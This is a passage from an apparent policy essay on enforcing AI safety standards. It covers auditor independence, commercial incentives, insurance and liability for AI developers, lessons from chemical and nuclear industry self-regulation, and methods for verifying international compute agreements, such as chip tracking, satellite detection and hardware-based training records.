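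Boeing's history supports the fourth commitment. Its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety until August 2019, after the crashes. The second commitment could also work well if the internal team is better protected from its managers than Boeing's checkers were.

The third is the weakest. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat used to, and nobody re-checks the result. According to the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully approve a weak control that works as designed. The companies had to hire an auditor within four weeks of the December meeting, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

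Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that provides accredited assessments of AI, and objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors would gain business if accreditation became compulsory, and a demanding scheme might exclude a non-profit like METR that knows the models better than they do. They are still right that the Accord leaves these questions about auditors open.

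The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they accepted that the commitments might become law. At these meetings they could set minimum qualifications for auditors, a common scope for audits and a date for the first reports without waiting for Congress. They would find it harder to give up choosing their own auditors, because each company would have to accept one it might have turned down.

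## Giving companies commercial reasons to comply

A company will accept a strict auditor more readily if passing the audit earns it money. In the compliance condition, C ≤ p × F + G + L, customers who prefer certified companies add to G, while insurers and courts can add to L. The larger C is, the more they need to add, and for a developer of advanced AI, a large part of C is the time testing takes.

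### A 60-day delay

Suppose a standard requires 60 days of testing before release, and an invented company called Larkfield has a model it could start selling today.

| Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|
| Profit lost for each day of delay | $1 million |
| Cost of tests, staff and auditors | $10 million |
| Chance that someone detects and proves a breach (p) | 10% |
| Penalty for a proven breach (F) | $200 million |
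| Revenue from the model | $1 billion |
| Certification premium (G): extra profit from customers who prefer certified models | 2% of revenue, or $20 million |
| Saving in damages and insurance (L) | $5 million |

Larkfield cares only about profit, and treats a 10% chance of losing $200 million as a cost of $20 million. Its rivals don't wait, and because its model will be out of date in a year, it can never recover the sales it loses to the delay.

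Complying costs Larkfield $70 million and brings in $45 million (20 + 20 + 5), so it earns $25 million more by skipping the tests. It would break even if the chance of detection rose to 22.5%, the certification premium rose to 4.5% of revenue, or the tests took 35 days.

The next table shows Larkfield's net gain from complying, in millions of dollars, as the two rates change.

| Chance of detection | No premium | 2% premium | 4% premium | 6% premium |
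|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −55 | −35 | −15 | +5 |
| 10% | −45 | −25 | −5 | +15 |
| 25% | −15 | +5 | +25 | +45 |
| 50% | +35 | +55 | +75 | +95 |

Each percentage point of price premium adds $10 million to the incentive to comply, while each point added to the chance of detection adds only $2 million, because the revenue is five times the penalty. But the chance of detection can rise much further. Raising it from 5% to 50% adds $90 million, while raising the premium from zero to 6% adds $60 million. A regulator can also increase detection directly by sending more auditors, but nobody can order customers to pay more.

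So far Larkfield has skipped the tests openly and gone without a certificate, but it could instead cut them short and claim the certificate anyway. It would then lose the premium only if caught, so honest testing would protect only 10% of the $20 million. The benefits of honesty fall to $27 million, and tripling the premium to 6% adds just $4 million. Honesty now pays only if the detection rate is at least about 30%. Detection matters much more in this case because cheats gain almost as much from a higher premium as honest companies do.

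### Customers and government buyers

A certification premium exists only if buyers can refuse uncertified products. A bank that can choose from dozens of office software suppliers can insist on a certificate. But if only three companies sell an AI model good enough for its needs, and the best model is uncertified, the bank may well buy it anyway.

Some companies that build products on top of AI models already see commercial value in certificates. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable, whose platform lets people without technical training create software, was the first coding-agent platform to earn a certificate called AIUC-1. The standard has 51 requirements and requires outsiders to run adversarial tests every quarter. Lovable wanted to win over the corporate purchasing teams that decide whether employees may use its product.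 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, also earned the certificate. Its technology has users at more than three quarters of the Fortune 500, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

These buyers mostly want to protect themselves. AIUC-1 covers practices such as keeping passwords secret and running code where it can't do damage. A purchasing team has little reason to pay extra for evidence that a model won't help a stranger make a pathogen.

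Government buyers could ask for that evidence, since they act for the public. So far they have mostly asked about other things. California, for example, recently began requiring AI companies that want state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Cybersecurity is a stronger precedent. Since November 2025 the US Department of Defense has been phasing in a requirement that contractors hold a set level of cybersecurity certification to win many of its contracts.

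A similar rule for AI could change Larkfield's decision. If governments provided $100 million of its revenue, and it made 40 cents of profit on each dollar, their refusal to buy without a certificate would add $40 million to G, well over the $25 million shortfall. But the agencies would have to stick to the rule, and a defence ministry that thinks the uncertified model is the best one will be tempted to grant itself a waiver.

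### Insurance

Insurers can act as private regulators because they profit from their customers' safety. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that an insurer with lower risks can charge less and win customers, and that preventing accidents after it has sold a policy saves it money. Car insurers therefore offer safety training and devices that monitor driving. Fortune (2025) traced the history of insurers promoting safety through Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, the laboratories that test electrical appliances and the car insurers' crash tests. Rune Kvist, who co-founded the company behind AIUC-1, wants to repeat that history with AI.

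For this to work, the insurer has to be able to tell a careful company from a careless one at a reasonable cost, and has to owe enough after an accident to make checking worthwhile.

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, and people disagree about how well it has worked. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, credits cyber insurers with improving security across many companies through long questionnaires and lower premiums for good safeguards. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, found that most damage from malicious attacks is still uninsured, that premiums and terms swing widely from year to year, and that insurers are only beginning to learn how to price the risk. FDD's evidence seems more relevant, because insurers' questionnaires don't show whether any company became safer.

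Many insurers have started by refusing to cover AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, an American body that writes standard policy wording, has drafted three optional clauses, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes generative AI from a business's general liability cover, so the insurer won't pay for injuries, property damage or harms such as defamation that arise from it. The other two remove narrower parts of the cover.

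Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage from coverage, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. WR Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, while AIG asked for permission but had no immediate plans to use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August 2026.

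Many other policies don't mention AI at all. This omission could lead to disputes over claims, according to a September report (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The exclusions were still spreading in November, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

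An insurance exclusion for AI does not directly improve safety, because it applies equally to careful and careless companies. It may help indirectly, since a hospital whose own policy no longer covers AI mistakes has a good reason to choose a supplier with its own insurance.

Some insurers are selling that cover. In September, CFC explicitly included AI in its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*), and in November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The insurer Chaucer and the AI insurance specialist Armilla split the risk between two policies, one for ordinary computer breaches and the other for losses from a model's wrong answers or an agent's actions, according to Reinsurance News.

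AIUC-1 goes further by tying the insurance to the certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which wrote the standard, also arranges cover through Lloyd's of London for customers of certified agents. This could partly solve the problem of Gujarat's pollution auditors, who lost nothing by passing a dirty plant. A certifier that has to pay when a certified product fails will be more reluctant to approve a bad one. The size of this effect depends on the company's share of the loss, and the insurers at Lloyd's may carry most of it.

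Nearly all this cover is for everyday failures by businesses that use or sell AI products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could just about absorb a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars. It considers larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon, almost uninsurable, and it expects that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse. These are the main dangers that standards for advanced AI address, but for now insurance gives developers less reason to prevent them than to prevent everyday errors, such as a model inventing a refund policy.

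### Liability and safe harbours

If victims can sue, a developer has to weigh the cost of tests against the damages it may owe. But to win damages, a victim has to identify the model involved, connect it to the harm and satisfy the court's rules on fault, all of which is difficult when an AI agent breaks into a company. As Stan noted in the article on Lovable, computer misuse laws were written for human intruders, and product liability may not apply to the developer.

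The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make European law stricter for products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts will presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so compliance will also help a company defend itself in court.

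Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senate negotiators had earlier drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That bill could raise or lower developers' liability, since the federal duty might be stronger or weaker than the state laws it replaced.

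A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it has followed a standard. California tried to create one through a bill, SB 813, but each new draft offered less protection.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification in an injury case |
|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | A defence, unless the company caused the harm through intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes reasonable care, but the victim can rebut this with evidence |
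| Law signed in September 2026 | A qualifying audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The law firm Pillsbury described the first version of SB 813, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the second. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the enacted text.

The changes affect how much certification is worth to a company. Suppose Larkfield faces a $100 million claim and has a 30% chance of losing. If a presumption of reasonable care cut that chance to 10%, certification would be worth $20 million, most of what Larkfield needs to break even. If an audit were only one piece of evidence and cut the chance to 25%, it would be worth $5 million.

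Critics of safe harbours reasonably object that, if the standard is weak, the victims of a certified model bear the loss and the developer has less reason to do anything the standard doesn't require. The first version therefore went too far. The presumption in the second seems a reasonable compromise, because a victim with evidence of carelessness could still win. The bill would also have let the state revoke a certifier's authority if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

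The final law doesn't require companies to undergo an audit and offers them little if they do. The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for its most qualified auditors, and a register of all AI auditors is due a year later, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because California would have its own auditing regime while international standards were still developing. If companies then needed a separate audit in each place, C would rise.

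A safe harbour is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Supporters of certification therefore have a reason to support laws that make AI companies easier to sue, as long as certified companies get some protection. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Combined with the CLAIM Act, which would increase liability, the draft bill would give developers a credible way to show they had taken care.

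### Investors and lenders

Lenders can charge risky companies higher interest. If a safety certificate lowered the interest rate on $10 billion of a company's debt by a tenth of a percentage point, the company would save $10 million a year. Lenders can also write safety conditions into a loan, much as aircraft lessors require airlines to maintain planes to a leading regulator's standards.

Lenders, however, care about being repaid, and a model can endanger outsiders without endangering repayment. A certificate would matter much more to them if a company couldn't sell its model without one. Investors therefore probably amplify the pressure from penalties and customer demand more than they create new pressure. There is little sign so far that AI companies with safety certificates borrow more cheaply.

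Large pension and index funds own shares in most of the economy, so a cyberattack that shut down ports and banks could cost them more than they made on an AI company. But they often can't outvote the founders. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A fund that disagrees can sell its shares, but that does little to a company that isn't trying to raise money.

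### Reputation

A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI and 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation (Beinsure's *86% of Americans back independent AI safety standards* (2026)). But the poll doesn't show how many people would give up a better chatbot for a certified one.

Reputation is a stronger incentive when one company's disaster damages the whole industry, because rivals then have a reason to watch each other. American chemical makers and nuclear utilities each set up a safety programme after such a disaster, with very different results.

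### Chemicals, certificates and reactors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the late 1980s the American chemical industry's trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to reduce pollution and prevent accidents, but they assessed themselves, and the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking the code.

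King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government to compare each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Members may have relied on the programme's good name instead of cutting pollution, though neither study could observe their motives.

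ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has done somewhat better. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, examined more than 3,000 American plants that were major sources of air pollution. Certified plants cut their emissions faster than uncertified ones, even after adjusting for each plant's past emissions, its record with regulators and its company's choice to join. Such adjustments are never complete, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) also found that companies used the certificate largely to reassure distant buyers, and that it didn't indicate unusually clean plants. Buyers could reasonably treat it as evidence that a company was managing its pollution, but not that its pollution was low.

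The nuclear utilities went much further. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know where a plant's managers might hide a problem. The teams grade each plant, and INPO shares the grades with the heads of all the utilities at a private meeting. The utilities' own insurance company considers the grades when it sets premiums.

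In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) concluded from interviews and documents that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had greatly improved how utilities ran their plants. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the early 1990s. There was no comparison group, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the fall INPO caused.

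The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board directly, and the chief executive left early the next year.

| Programme | Who checks | What a failing company can lose |
|---|---|---|
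| Responsible Care, in its first years | The company itself | Very little |
| ISO 14001 | An auditor the company pays | Its certificate and some customers |
| INPO | Experts from other utilities | Its peers' respect, cheaper insurance and, through the NRC, its licence |

Programmes with stronger checks and penalties generally had better results, which is consistent with the compliance condition, although three programmes in three industries are too few to be conclusive. The chemical association seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s.

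Most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so INPO's members could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lack this advantage because they compete for the same customers. The standards authority they are planning would resemble early Responsible Care unless it gets inspectors its members don't control and a penalty large enough to matter to them.

### Whether competition can raise safety

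Some people think competition will make AI safer, as companies try to win customers' trust. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt interviewed experts from across the aviation industry to find out whether competitive pressure was making companies careless with AI. According to the publisher's announcement, which Longterm Wiki reposted, Hunt found few signs that companies were cutting safety to keep up with rivals, and some signs that competition was slowly raising standards.

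Although airlines' thin profit margins made a race to the bottom plausible, *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) reports that companies were keeping AI away from flight controls and using it for jobs such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes. They invested in testing voluntarily, because the aftermath of the 737 MAX crashes had shown them how damaging the fines, lost contracts and harm to their reputation from a failure could be.

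Hunt's evidence gives stronger support to the claim that competition needn't destroy safety than to the claim that competition produces it. Aviation companies can't sell an aircraft until a regulator approves it, so they have little to gain by rushing. They also avoid competing over safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Hunt also tentatively found that military aviation was even more cautious about automation than commercial aviation, which is the opposite of what one would expect if market competition were the main cause of caution.

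Commercial pressure can also work against safety, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing launched it in 2011, when Airbus was winning large orders for a more efficient version of its competing aircraft, and the pressure to catch up contributed to the decisions that led to the crashes. Approval rules normally limit the effect of such pressure, but the people checking the design worked for Boeing.

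AI developers have no comparable approval system to restrain them, as some of them recognize. The California committee's analysis quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argued in June that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, as aircraft do, and that a regulator should be able to block them. A company would have less reason to ask for such regulation if it expected customers to reward safety enough.

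### Losses larger than the company

Even a well-designed liability law can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Now suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $25 million, so a company that considered only its profits wouldn't buy it.

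Governments could respond by making insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers. The insurer would charge the developer a lower premium if it bought the safeguard. If premiums matched expected losses, the developer would need about $150 billion of cover, on top of its own assets, before the safeguard paid for itself. That is several times what *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates private insurers could provide. Compulsory cover of $20 billion would not give the developer enough financial reason to guard against the worst disasters, but it would compensate victims of smaller ones and give an insurer a reason to inspect the company.

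Pooled insurance can cover larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators buy about $500 million of ordinary insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Each operator therefore has money at stake in the others' safety and a reason to take INPO's inspections seriously.

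A pool for AI would have far fewer members. To reach $150 billion, each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would have to promise $25 billion. Google could probably pay, but smaller members might not be able to, especially if the disaster also destroyed public confidence in AI and cut everyone's revenue. A government could guarantee the remainder, but taxpayers could then be subsidising the riskiest companies. To limit this, the government could charge developers more for the guarantee if their audit results were worse.

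### Outsiders, uninformed buyers and rivals

Pools and compulsory cover also help with harm to people who aren't customers, because an insurer has to pay a stranger's claim as well as a customer's. They help less when nobody can prove where the harm came from. If a terrorist used three different models to plan an attack, a court might not be able to hold any one developer responsible. A pool could pay the victims without deciding who was responsible, but its members would then share the cost of the most careless company's mistakes, so they would need the right to inspect each other.

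Buyers' ignorance is harder to guard against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. If experts struggle with this, a hospital's purchasing department can't be expected to tell a good safety certificate from a bad one. It will pay the same for either, so developers will choose the cheaper certifier. Accreditation and random re-checks can partly prevent this. Making certifiers share the losses can also help, at least for failures common enough to produce claims.

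Racing is probably the most serious objection, because it makes compliance more expensive. Suppose $800,000 of the $1 million that Larkfield loses each day is sales to rivals who have already released their models. If every company had to wait 60 days, Larkfield would not lose those sales, and the rule would cost it $22 million instead of $70 million. It would have much less reason to lobby against such a rule than to ignore a voluntary one.

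A voluntary agreement to wait wouldn't have the same effect, because each company could still gain by releasing first. Waiting costs less only if every company is confident that the others can't cheat. A domestic regulator with access to the companies can provide that confidence. If a rival is in another country, Larkfield's own government has to find out whether that company is waiting.

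## Verifying that other countries comply

Larkfield's government can send inspectors to Larkfield, but not to a rival company abroad unless the rival's government lets them in. Without inspectors, it has only that government's promise that the rival is waiting the full 60 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, points out that a country that holds back alone could put itself at a strategic disadvantage and still face the same dangers from other countries' models.

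Some invented numbers show how much proof a government might want. Suppose two countries consider a limit on the riskiest training. If both keep to it, each gains 10. If one secretly breaks it, the other loses 30. Without an agreement, both get 0. If h is the chance that the other country is honest, signing pays when

10h − 30(1 − h) > 0, so h > 75%

Few rivals trust each other that much. Verification can raise h, because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. It can also reduce the loss by giving early warning. If the loss fell from 30 to 5, signing would be worthwhile with h above only 33%. Even imperfect verification can therefore make an agreement worthwhile, as long as it is quick. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the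 options for arms control and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

### A working regulator and a secret project

To verify that a country complies with an AI standard, other countries need to know where its large computing sites are, what training runs take place there, how the models performed in their tests, and what its national regulator did about the results.

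The regulator's conduct is the easiest of these to check. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check it through jurisdictional certification. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so a developer wouldn't have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors. An auditor could ask the regulator for a list of every model it assessed in the past year, pick five, and follow each one from the developer's report to the final decision. Well-written laws would do little good if the regulator approved a model that had failed its tests. Countries score worst on enforcement in ICAO's audits of governments, which suggests that AI auditors should look hardest there.

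But even a perfect audit of the regulator can't show that the country has no secret project, because an honest regulator may not know about a military laboratory. Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence AI out of their proposal because they expect progress there to be slow. The Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft too, but that does less harm, since a badly maintained air force plane mostly endangers its own crew. Other countries might fear an AI model built for military hacking more than any other model.

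A government can prove that its regulator works by opening the files, but to prove that it has no secret AI project, it would have to account for every place where one could be. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts: confirming that declared work is described accurately, that it follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no unknown data centres exist. They warn that the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. For example, if verifiers had a 99% chance of catching a false report but a 20% chance of finding an undeclared site, a project at such a site would probably go undetected.

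Aviation mostly avoids the problem of verifying that other countries comply. A foreign airliner has to land in the country it might endanger, where officials can inspect it, and nobody gains much from running an airline in secret. An AI training run gives foreign officials no similar chance to inspect it. People in Paris may receive only a model's answers, sent from computers on another continent, and if the developer keeps the model for internal use, they receive nothing they could examine.

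### Six ways of checking

| Method | What it detects | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Sites and training runs that a country admits to | Locations; possibly training methods | Usable now |
| Visits to data centres | Whether a site matches its declaration | Whatever inspectors see and hear | Usable now, with permission |
| Tracking advanced chips | Who owns the chips and roughly where they are | Companies' computing capacity | Trade records now; registries and location checks soon |
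| Satellite and power data | Large sites and how busy they are | Little from satellites; activity levels from power data | Usable now for large sites; weak on what the chips are doing |
| Chip-based records | What the chips computed | Models, code and data, unless the design protects them | Research, with early pilots |
| Joint testing by national institutes | What a declared model can do | Test questions and model weights, unless software hides them | Usable now between allies; research between rivals |

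Verification starts with declarations, because most of the other methods test whether a declaration is true. Baker and colleagues separate declarations of who owns large groups of chips from declarations of how the owners use them. Ownership is the less sensitive kind, and even the United States and the Soviet Union made similar disclosures when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations of use are far more sensitive because they involve model weights and training code.

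*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineer's assessment of 20 proposed methods, found that cloud companies already record, for billing, much of what a declaration would need, such as which chips a customer used and for how long. However, American, British and EU rules have all relied on companies' self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

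Site visits are the most direct check. At a site declared to hold 100,000 chips, an inspector could choose 299 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If all 299 are there, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the declared chips are missing. But counting chips doesn't show how they are being used, because a rack looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

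*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. An inspector who can stay in the building, read the logs and question the engineers needs fewer special devices. The drawback is that inspectors remember what they see. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that both sides can examine a computer program, unlike a person, to make sure it keeps only the information it needs.

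Chip tracking is promising because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies make the special memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An international registry could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

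Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had matched only 15% of the total to specific sites, though it was looking only for the largest sites. The 4.5 million untraced chips probably belong mostly to ordinary businesses, but together they could fill 45 sites of 100,000 chips each.

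A chip could also help confirm its own location. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This method could show whether a chip is in Texas or Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it is in.

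Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Large cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable. The 10-megawatt limit rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. There are probably more now, but an inspectorate could still visit most of them.

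Electricity use shows how busy a site is, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would confuse the two. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing a site could be doing. The limit became much tighter when the verifier could also rerun the declared work and compare.

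Chip-based records would provide the strongest evidence. At intervals during training, the chip or a device attached to it would store a hash of the model. Later, the developer would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on computers that both governments trust, perhaps in a neutral data centre. Matching hashes would show that the declaration was accurate. The other government would learn only the result. MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, similarly suggests in its *Summary* (2026) keeping logs and rerunning a fraction of the work.

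This technology is not ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the chips and another four years for them to spread widely, so a project that began today would finish between 2032 and 2034. Devices attached to existing chips could arrive sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips and a test site, run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but the published test results are a good way to check whether that optimism is justified.

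Joint testing is further along. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a system that runs one party's tests on another party's data while hiding each side's secrets from the other. Harack thinks institutes could use this approach widely today for commercial models, but wouldn't trust current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

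Rival governments could start by testing models whose weights are already public, many of which are Chinese. If American and Chinese institutes ran the same test on the same public model and got different results, they would know that their methods differed, since neither could have tampered with the model. They could reconcile their methods before either had to show the other anything secret.

### How long a large training run takes

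Verification plans often concentrate on training runs above a compute threshold, a set number of calculations. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The time such a run takes is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and does useful work 40% of the time. Then 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and a run of 10^26 operations takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

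| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate power | 10 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Time for 10^26 operations | 289 days | 29 days |
| Time for 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold) | 29 days | 3 days |

Satellites should be able to find the larger site easily, but inspectors might miss its training run. A visit on one random day a year would have only an 8% chance of falling within the larger site's 29-day run, compared with 79% for the smaller site's 289-day run. For the largest sites, verifiers therefore need either continuous records or permission to stay on site.

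### Why a fixed threshold wears out

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, and the computing needed to train one may fall more slowly, so the next table also includes a rate of 3-fold a year, chosen for illustration. The table shows how many H100-speed chips a developer would need to train a dangerous ability in 100 days, assuming that this takes 10^26 operations today.

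| | Chips needed if requirements fall 13-fold a year | Chips needed if they fall 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| In one year | 2,200 | 9,600 |
| In two years | 170 | 3,200 |

At either rate, the run would fit within a year in a site with fewer than 10,000 chips, the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. It would also fall below a threshold of 10^26, although the resulting model would be just as dangerous.

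Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models that are no longer unusually large, while missing smaller ones with the ability it was meant to control.

Lowering the threshold would keep the dangerous models covered, but inspectors would then have to watch far more sites and companies. Experts also disagree on where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four treaty proposals and found outright bans on training starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the lowest limit and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI. A developer with 10,000 chips could reach that limit in about three days.

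Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should concentrate on the newest abilities, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before they spread. That seems the most realistic aim. Governments can still use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing first, provided that they review it as often as they review the tests.

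### Whether verification is feasible

Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable, even if algorithms improve quickly and the rules have to cover sensitive government work. Their ratings vary widely by type of agreement.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
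| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, because states could combine six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

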